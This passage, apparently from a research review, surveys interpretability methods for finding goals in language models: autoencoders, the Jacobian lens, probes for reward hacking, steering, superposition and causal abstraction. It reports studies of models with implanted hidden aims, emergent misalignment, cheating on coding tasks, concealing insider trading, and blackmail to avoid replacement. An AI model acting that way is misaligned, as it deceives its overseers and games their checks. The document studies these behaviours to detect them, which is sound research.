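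Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for the single cause of the odd behaviours in the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an autoencoder and no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for studying activations. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found texts from the autoencoder that linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases. These texts appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the circuit researchers had also found their features.

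A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general data did not help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models. But an agent that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the fictional Oxford paper almost immediately.

Success in this test is limited evidence about the model's goals. A report counted as successful if it established that the model knew about its reward model's biases as a documented phenomenon. A model could know about these biases without having a goal related to them. The network that writes the texts also begins as a copy of the audited model, so it starts with what that model learned from the Oxford documents. An activation that encoded only chocolate might be enough to make it write about reward models. Running the same autoencoder on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would show how often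 this happens.

Some evidence suggests that the texts do depend on the activations. Texts from autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while texts from those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular preferences, although both sets of autoencoders began with the same knowledge. Circuit tracing had also found no features for reward-model bias in the later layers. Perhaps the middle layers represent the general aim and the later ones represent only the behaviour that aim calls for in the current conversation.

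### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations more cheaply, as a list of words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would change the activations in the last layer, both at the same word and at every later one. Averaging this effect over a thousand texts gives one matrix *J* for each layer. For an activation *h*, the scores of all the words in the model's vocabulary are then

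*W* × *J* × *h*

where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last activations into scores for words. (The full method also rescales *Jh* before this last step.) A word scores high if the activation would, in an average context, make the model more likely to say it now or later.

The highest-scoring words are often ones the model never outputs. For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

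Only about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations. Gurnee and colleagues argue that they work as a shared workspace from which many parts of the network read, a comparison they take from a theory of human consciousness. To test what depends on this workspace, they removed the ten most active directions at every word, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy dropped to nearly zero on questions that required the model to work out an intermediate step without writing it down. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But it could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive and find an answer in a passage. It also did much better on mathematics problems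 when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate steps internally.

The same piece of information can affect behaviour both through the workspace and outside it. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

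If goals work like this, changing an aim in the workspace might change a model's reasoning and self-reports but not its habits. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised bad behaviour could bypass the workspace. The shortcut from cooking to chocolate may be an example, though they did not test this.

Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim. At the start of this model's answers, a lens that uses *J* ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the readings of a comparison model without the hidden aim. A simpler lens that leaves out *J* found neither word in the trained model, so it gave no hint of the aim this way.

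Features, written descriptions and lists of words all indicate that this model represents reward-model bias in every conversation. But a list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other, so "reward" and "bias" could be part of the idea that the model should exploit its reward model's biases, that it should avoid them, or only that they exist.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raises a related worry in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. He was very impressed that the lens revealed these two words, because researchers had found it hard to uncover this model's aim. But he thinks this kind of training may make a model think about its narrow subject all the time, and he isn't sure how far the result would generalize to models whose aims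 nobody implanted.

Nanda and two junior researchers also repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping directions changed the model's reports as expected, but only weakly, and the multilingual experiment worked. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the replication contained mistakes. For facts with an unstated middle step, swapping the directions for the final answers always worked better than swapping those for the middle step, possibly because the questions were too easy. Nanda considers the main claim confirmed, but his replication did not include the models with implanted goals.

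### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves across many subjects even when developers do not implant a goal. Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Later that year, Soligo and colleagues found that much of the change lay along a single direction. They fine-tuned an open Qwen model on bad medical advice, then subtracted its average activations during acceptable answers from those during misaligned ones. Adding this difference to the original model's activations made that model give misaligned answers. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model eliminated most of its misaligned answers. Removing the same direction also worked on models they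 had fine-tuned on other kinds of harmful advice, so different training data had led to much the same internal change.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model before and after similar fine-tuning. A few features had become more active. In ordinary text, the most influential one responded mainly to the words of morally dubious characters, so they called it a toxic persona feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model made them less common. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

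Both results show that a broad disposition can have a simple representation, but a disposition is not the same as a goal. The same unpleasant character might give dangerous medical advice and praise a tyrant, though the two do not bring about any one outcome. Work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, treats such changes as changes in character. A goal would show in how the model responded to obstacles. If a user rejected the dangerous advice, a model that aimed to harm the user would try another way to do so, whereas one that had only taken on a nasty character might be rude.

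A later case also suggests that no single setting governs a model's conduct in every context. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model synthetic documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward in coding environments like those Anthropic uses for its products. The model learned to cheat on a large share of tasks and began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Safety training then made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. If a single direction was responsible, the context must have controlled how active it was.

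Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to this model at four stages, using 40 ordinary programming requests. One request was for a function to check credit card numbers and mentioned no test that the model could cheat on. The researchers made the answer begin with "I" and read the activations at that word. At the first stage, before the model was trained on the documents or by reward, the lens showed words such as "code" and "request". At the three later stages, it showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". On requests unrelated to programming, these words did not appear at any stage.

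The words were already prominent once the model had read the documents, before any training by reward, so reading about cheating was enough to produce much of the signal. Training on the coding tasks made the words more prominent, and safety training made them less prominent without removing them. The increase during the coding tasks could reflect a growing inclination to cheat, or it could come from the time the model had spent cheating during training. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this result. He suspects that emergent misalignment has a very prominent direction and is easy to detect by other means.

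### Preferences and cheating in ordinary models

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues looked for something closer to a general goal in models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. Larger models chose more consistently. A linear probe could also predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations while the model read the outcome's description, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models.

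As with any probe, this shows only that the information is present. A model needs some representation of how good or bad people consider an outcome just to discuss it. It might use that representation when someone asks it to choose between outcomes but not when it works on a task.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously correct answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices. They then wrote the beginning of its reply so that it chose the option the model had not preferred. Right after this choice, the lens showed a strong "BUT", far stronger than when the reply chose the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. In the one case where it backtracked, it said only that it had no preferences. When the researchers made the reply begin with a factual error, or with an obviously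 wrong account of what someone else would prefer, the model defended the mistake only 3% of the time.

So the model represented the conflict with its preference, but the preference did not control what it wrote. Perhaps preferences like these are weaker than the pressure to be consistent with what the model has already written. In any case, a model that pursued the outcomes it ranked highest should have defended them more often.

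Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, examines reward hacking in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). A model reward hacks when it earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. Goodfire tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents, and counted between 50% and 96% of attempts as reward hacking. Its researchers compared average activations on simple synthetic code examples and found a direction that accompanies this behaviour. They report that probes for this direction catch cases missed by a second language model that reads the first one's written reasoning, and that the probes also work well beyond the data used to train them.

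Goodfire concludes that the models "know" when they are cheating. As evidence, it lists the internet passages that most strongly activate the direction. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test, and another an image-processing network that hid information it would need later. These examples are good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure. But both passages are about someone else's cheating, so the direction can be active in a model that has no intention to cheat. Having a model review another programmer's dishonest code would be a useful check. If the probe gave the same reading as when the model cheats, it would be detecting the subject of cheating rather than the model's intention to cheat.

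The definition of cheating also affects how a probe's results should be interpreted. Goodfire's examples include recognizing an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently. A probe that mostly detected thoughts about tests would do well on many of these cases, and it could be useful for monitoring even if it was weak evidence of the model's aims.

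### When the signal appears and what it changes

The same internal signal can accompany a goal, a character the model has adopted, awareness that something is wrong, or plain thought about a subject. The timing of the signal can help distinguish them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the misreported answer. The researchers conclude that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. Circuit tracing supported this by showing that the model had worked out its own answer before the tool ran, and that this answer had more influence than the tool's.

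By this standard, the hidden aim that Marks and colleagues implanted looks more like a cause of the model's answers than something added afterward. Its features are active before the model begins to answer, and suppressing them changes what it says. The model also acts on preferences it has only just learned about, which neither separate habits nor awareness alone would explain. However, a character trait of wanting to please reward models could produce the same behavior. The difference between a goal and a trait is small here, because either would lead the model to work out what its reward model scores highly and provide it.

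Thinking about a subject may also be part of how a disposition works. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on reflections about ethical principles, which it learned to write when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarize the progress of an agent that had invented a software bug. After the training, the model's dishonesty score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had also become more prominent in its activations. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal had no effect on the model before this training.

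In a second test, which gave the model roles with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it only to 0.23. The removal also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. Part of the trained honesty was therefore either in other directions or outside what the lens can detect. Still, concepts that seem to be only what the model is thinking about can clearly account for much of a change in behaviour. Researchers need to remove these concepts and observe the model's behaviour to find out whether they do so in a particular case, because their presence alone is consistent with all of these interpretations.

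### Whether an objective is the model's own

Even if an objective causes a model's behaviour, someone may have supplied it from outside the model. Shkolnikov (2026) examines this problem for deception in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system trades and denies doing so a quarter of the time, even though nothing in it favours deceiving anyone.

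In experiments on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, Shkolnikov measured which answer each model assigned a higher probability before it produced any text. The measurement matters because language models usually pick words partly at random, so they can give the less probable answer. In one experiment, the models answered questions about an equipment log. Where random choice could produce a false answer, about one answer in five was false, including cases where the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability.

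In another experiment, the model played Alpha, a trading system that had bought shares after a secret tip. Its manager, Amy, asked whether it had received inside information. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not already know about it than when she did, so the models' answers depended on whether a lie could mislead her. But the effect was much larger for questions phrased positively (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than for questions phrased negatively (8 and 1).

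If the model were pursuing the objective it had been given, the objective's effect on its answers should have depended on what a lie would achieve. Shkolnikov told Alpha to maximize returns, which made concealment more likely even when it would forfeit the profits. For positively phrased questions, concealment in Gemma rose by 12 points when it protected the profits and by 3 when it forfeited them. In Qwen, it rose by 9 and 4 points. The models may have associated a profit-seeking trader with dishonesty instead of working out which answer would preserve the profits. But the models did poorly on checks of whether they understood the payoffs in these conditions, so the comparison is weak.

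Shkolnikov also tested whether a model given a reason to deceive would come up with the deception on its own. One prompt told Alpha to protect its profits and explained that admitting the tip would cost it the gains. Another added the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models could reason first, and he cut off their reasoning before it stated an answer, the gap was still 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

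Shkolnikov concludes that none of the designs he tested shows that a deceptive objective is the model's own, because the prompt, the training data or the software around the model could have supplied it. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from a role-play in which the prompt sets the goal. But a general requirement to rule out these sources may be impossible to meet. He argues that training and input determine a language model's responses, apart from random choices, so its behaviour is compatible with an objective that came entirely from outside. He suggests that a system might need to learn through interaction with the physical world to have objectives of its own, but objectives learned that way would also have outside causes.

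It is more useful to distinguish where an objective came from and where it is now. Marks and colleagues supplied their model's aim, but that aim is now in the weights, affects conversations on unrelated subjects and needs no prompt to activate it. Shkolnikov himself describes the dangerous case as an internal objective that persists when prompts and testing conditions change, and researchers can test for persistence without settling where the objective came from. Alpha's objective, by contrast, was in the prompt, and the experiments did not test whether any part of it would remain after someone deleted it from the prompt.

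### From implanted goals to unplanned ones

Researchers can use implanted goals to test their tools because they already know what the tools should find. But these goals may be easier to find than others. The documents about the Oxford paper gave the model a name for its aim and a description of behaviour that served it. An aim that emerged gradually from millions of rewarded actions might have no name. The Jacobian lens could miss such an aim because it can only list single words from the model's vocabulary. A written description might mention only the behaviour.

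Some results from ordinary models suggest that the tools can find causes nobody planted, though these causes are not always goals. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language, which an observer might have taken for a strange preference. According to descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained, the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. This led them to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The model had learned to guess the user's native language and reply in it, and in these cases it guessed wrong.

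An experiment on Opus 4.6 came closer to testing an unplanned goal. A user asked for a random odd number, but an earlier instruction in the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the written description of its activations, changed it to say that even numbers carried a penalty, and converted the difference into a steering vector. Adding the vector at a single point in the prompt made the model give odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward, and the model adjusted its answer accordingly. Like the edits to the cheese channels in the maze, this changes something closer to a belief than a goal. The experiment does not explain why the model follows the reward instead of the user, and the researchers note that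 its behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

Judging what a model would do outside a test is even harder. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model then mentioned a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nanda suspects that part of the effect comes from preventing the model from writing those words, since what it writes affects its later reasoning. In most runs, the altered model still refused for ethical reasons.

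A model that learned its goal from reward alone, without documents describing that goal, would better resemble a model with unplanned goals. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward one for exploiting a particular scoring mistake and the other for avoiding it, and test whether their methods could distinguish the copies. Representing the mistake would help both copies earn reward, so a method that detected only this representation, and not the goal, would give the same result for each.

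## How the verdict depends on the units examined

Experiments so far have looked for goals in many units, including neurons, channels, attention heads, directions for single words and sparse autoencoder features. One researcher could find that a goal lies along a single direction, another could find that it is spread across hundreds of neurons, and both could be right about the same network.

### Turning the axes

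Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations *n*₁ and *n*₂, and later layers compute an agent's target column as

*t* = (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / √2

The same neurons also encode the agent's battery level, *b* = (*n*₂ − *n*₁) / √2. When the target is column 7 and the battery level is 1, the activations are 4.24 and 5.66, and neither equals the column number. As in the planner that stored a sum and a difference, moving the target requires changing both neurons together. Moving it to column 4 means lowering each activation by 2.12.

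This code is distributed if we treat neurons as the basic units. But rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates *t* and *b*, in which one axis represents the target alone, even though the network hasn't changed. And since *n*₁ = (*t* − *b*) / √2, the neuron looks like a mixture if we treat *t* and *b* as the basic units instead.

Whether neurons are a special unit of analysis depends on the part of the network. Some layers apply a function to each neuron separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, which sets the neurons' axes apart from other directions. The residual stream of a transformer, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, has no such function. An engineer could rotate it, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and get a network that behaves in essentially the same way, so counting neurons there tells us very little.

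### Several drives in any coordinates

A rotation can gather one scattered quantity onto one axis, but it cannot merge several drives into a single goal. In a heuristic bundle, the push towards action *a* in situation *s* is a sum of gated terms:

push(*a*) = *k*₁(*s*) × *d*₁(*a*, *s*) + *k*₂(*s*) × *d*₂(*a*, *s*) + …

Here *d*₁ measures how strongly the first drive favours the action, and the gate *k*₁ measures how active that drive is. With a single goal variable *z*, the push is instead *f*(*a*, *s*, *z*), where *z* is the target in every situation.

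A hypothetical agent heads for yellow objects in corridors and for the exit in open rooms. It has two gates, one for each goal, with values (1, 0) in a corridor and (0, 1) in a room. After a 45-degree rotation, these become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The first coordinate is the same in both places, so it could easily be mistaken for a single constant goal. But if an experimenter doubles it in a corridor, the gates become 1.5 and 0.5, which draws the agent more strongly to yellow objects and slightly to the exit. No value of that coordinate would send the agent to some third place in both settings.

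The formula alone doesn't show that a network is a bundle, because every MLP layer in a transformer (the layers between its attention steps) computes a sum of gated terms, even in a network that plans. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron in these layers adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation. They call it a "context-gated steering vector". To tell whether the network is a bundle, one has to check whether the gates depend on a shared target. If they all depend on *z*, the network has one goal and many skills for pursuing it.

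An experimenter can test whether an agent has a single goal variable or a bundle of separate rules. The first step is to find an edit to the network that sends the agent to a blue door, using only corridors, and the second is to apply the same edit in open rooms. An agent with a single goal variable should head for the blue door there too, while one with a bundle of rules should still go for the exit or get lost. The door should change sides between trials to rule out an edit that just favours "left", and swapping the keys could rule out one that creates a false belief. If the edit fails in open rooms, the result is less conclusive, because the network might store copies of one target in different places for different settings. Fitting the edit on half of the kinds of situation and testing it on the rest would make that explanation less likely.

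### More features than neurons

Rotations are also not enough when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, because there are too few axes to give each feature its own. Two neurons can represent three features if the features have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which the next layer can treat as zero. When the first two are present together, their readings are both only 0.5. This arrangement, called superposition, therefore works well if features rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of neurons can fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons, so the interference between features can be small. But editing a goal in superposition would still slightly change any features that overlap with it.

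Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector *x* as

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *m* is usually much larger than the number of neurons, the *d*'s are directions it has learned, and the *f*'s are their strengths. Training reduces the error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² and also penalizes the strengths, so that nearly all of them are zero for any one input. The researcher chooses *m* and the size of the penalty, and with them how finely the autoencoder divides things up.

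The approximation can leave out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at the time into a language model usually made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. In practical use, the autoencoder used to audit the model with an implanted aim had no feature for that aim, and the autoencoders for the key-collecting agent had no features specific to a target.

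Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders can also produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random, as can probes and even some causal analyses. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A feature that appears to represent a goal is therefore weak evidence of a learned goal until someone has run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team still lists autoencoders among its ways of generating hypotheses, but considers interpretability in general "weak at being complete or precise".

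### The case for neurons

Nick Cammarata helped establish the idea of superposition and now thinks the field was wrong about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that neurons themselves are mostly legible. The original example of superposition was an image network that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata says no later part of the network uses that combination. He could interpret almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, but these did not mix unrelated things either.

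In Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, and about 7% had two related ones (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative). He thinks much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture is a neuron's original function with later extensions. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one function.

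Tests of prediction depend less on the choice of units. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which it used to distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen's expert layers, Qwen's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

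That last figure came from one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. When searching for goals, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Each of those neurons could have a single clear function without any of them storing the goal.

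Facts seem to work this way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. It also found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in the paper promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It has two functions if classified by what activates it, but only one if classified by what it contributes.

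Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both sides may be partly right. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If she is right, someone could read the neurons one by one and still find overlapping directions in the residual stream, where steering vectors usually act. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of weights, but testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs.

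Directions can also be unreliable units. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single steering vector trained to make a language model do four different tasks, each at a different strength. It also reports two vectors that each steered for their own task but steered for an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt optimized the vectors for these effects, so the results show what is possible in a network, not how it normally stores things. They are still a good reason to test supposed goal directions, and the directions behind emergent misalignment, at several strengths and in combination with other directions.

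### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more general approach that doesn't require choosing a unit first. Researchers write down a simple algorithm and check whether changes inside the network have the same effects as changes to the algorithm's variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm stores whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

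If the first pair of objects is two circles and the second is a square and a star, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". A researcher then replaces the activations thought to store the second comparison with those from an input whose second pair matches. The algorithm's answer changes to "yes", and the network's should too if those activations do store the comparison. The score is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. In a network trained on this task, no set of neurons served as the algorithm's variables, but rotating the layer's activations revealed them. For goals, the algorithm would be a planner and the variable would be its target.

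Networks may store some quantities in ways that no rotation can isolate, which is a reason to allow more flexible mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
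2. Every layer's activations still identify the input exactly.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions, which let the mapping recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and set the activations to values that make the network give that answer.

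The table agent on the coin grid shows that such a match is possible even when the mapping, rather than the agent, does all the planning. Suppose the agent's early layers register the coin, and a researcher wants to show that it has a target variable. The agent is at (4,3) and the new target is (4,5), so a planner would step up. The mapping can overwrite the agent's position with (7,1), where the table's entry is "up". By choosing a suitable false position at each step, the mapping can move the agent to any target it can reach using only steps right, up or down. The table has no entry for "left", so the third assumption fails for targets that require a step left.

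Sutter and colleagues got similar results in practice. They used flexible mappings to match language models with random weights to an algorithm for finishing a sentence in which one named person gives something to another. The match held on 100% of swaps, although those models cannot do the task. In a small network trained on the pairs task, rotations matched the algorithm for that task much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. Flexible mappings removed that difference, so a claim about which layer stores the comparisons depended on the kind of mapping.

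But the match failed when the test sentences contained names that the mapping had not been trained on. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this failure. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense under a very contrived mapping, but they think such a match explains little unless it predicts what the network will do with new inputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists further safeguards, such as giving each variable a separate part of the network and changing several variables at once. These reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Separate parts are especially important for questions of location because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement under interventions does not establish where each variable is.

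Restricting the mapping to rotations and other linear functions doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that registers the gender of a sentence's subject and affects nothing. Another direction determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that the verb direction is −1 for both, with positive values producing a plural. If a researcher takes the axis halfway between the two directions and replaces its value for "man" with its value for "woman", the verb direction rises from −1 to 2 and the verb becomes plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, although only the researcher's choice of axis connects them.

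They found such false variables in real models, using mappings slightly more flexible than rotations. One seemed to be the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable that other researchers had considered plausible. Swapping its value could change the tens digit, as expected from the algorithm. But removing the two dimensions used for the swap lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions made no difference on average. The small drop isn't conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts. The variable also looked false because the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output, whereas the two largely coincided for a genuine variable. A search for goals could go wrong in the same way, by combining a direction that represents an object the agent ignores with one that affects its moves.

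### Which claims survive

An edit replaces some numbers with others, and the agent's resulting behavior doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe those numbers. Claims about the effects of a fixed edit are therefore the safest, whereas claims about where a goal is stored usually depend on the choice of units.

| Claim | After a rotation within a layer | If any mapping is allowed |
|---|---|---|
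| The goal is in a few neurons | May fail | May fail |
| The goal lies along one direction | Holds | May fail |
| One layer stores the goal and another doesn't | Holds | May fail |
| A fixed edit redirects the agent in situations not used to find it | Holds | Holds |

The number of drives belongs with the last row, as long as the researcher fixes the edit in advance. A researcher who can choose a new edit for each situation can make any bundle look like a planner, as with the table agent.

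The maze network tracked cheese in eleven channels. If the eleven activations for a square rise and fall together, they lie along one direction, so "eleven copies" and "one direction" can describe the same code. But whichever units we use, zeroing channel 55 would have just as little effect, and edits would work just as badly for squares far from the mouse's usual route.

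## What each view implies for changing a model's goals

An engineer who wants to change a model's goal usually starts without knowing how the model stores it, so the first edits also provide the first evidence about this. That evidence is easy to misread, as a simplified version of the maze network's eleven cheese channels shows.

### Eleven equal channels

In this invented model, every channel has a 1 at the square with the cheese and a 0 everywhere else. The network adds the eleven channels together, square by square, and the agent goes to the square with the highest total. When the cheese is at square A, that square scores 11 and the others score 0.

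If an experimenter deletes one channel, A's score drops to 10 and the agent still goes there. Even after ten deletions, A wins 1 to 0. But if the experimenter keeps all eleven channels and writes a 12 into one of them at square B, B wins 12 to 11 and the agent goes to B. The channel carries an eleventh of the signal, but deleting it suggests that it has nothing to do with the target, while overwriting it suggests that it contains the whole target.

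The channel never contains a 12 in ordinary use. An experimenter who writes only zeros and ones has to move the 1 from A to B in at least six channels, which puts B ahead by 6 to 5. The number of channels they must change using ordinary values is a better guide to how widely the network spreads its target than whether one extreme value works.

The edited channel may contain no information about the target. Suppose a twelfth channel records how bright the maze is and is 0.5 at every square. The network adds this channel to the total, but this raises every square equally, so it doesn't affect where the agent goes. If the experimenter sets the channel's value at B to 12, B wins by 12 to 11.5. The edit works because the network adds the channel to the total, even though the channel has never contained any information about cheese.

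We can't infer from successful steering that a goal is localized where the edit was made, or from failed ablation that the goal is absent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes related preliminary work, in which a feature's connections to later parts of a language model predict whether steering with that feature will change behaviour.

### Overwriting a single goal variable

If a network has a single goal variable, an engineer could find where the network stores it, read the goal and replace it without changing the rest of the network. The edit would succeed if the system then pursued the new goal, as skillfully as before, in situations the engineer had not used to find the variable. The best tests of this approach edit facts instead of goals, because researchers can easily check whether a model has changed its answer.

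*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a method called causal tracing to locate facts. The researcher first adds noise to the name of a subject so that the model can no longer recall the fact. For example, the probability that the model places the Space Needle in Seattle drops from 92% to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations contain.

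They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a chosen layer, to make the model give a false answer instead. They scored each edit as

(*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

where *p* is the probability of the false answer. If editing worked best where the model stores a fact, this score should have risen with the tracing effect. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

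One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has accumulated in others.

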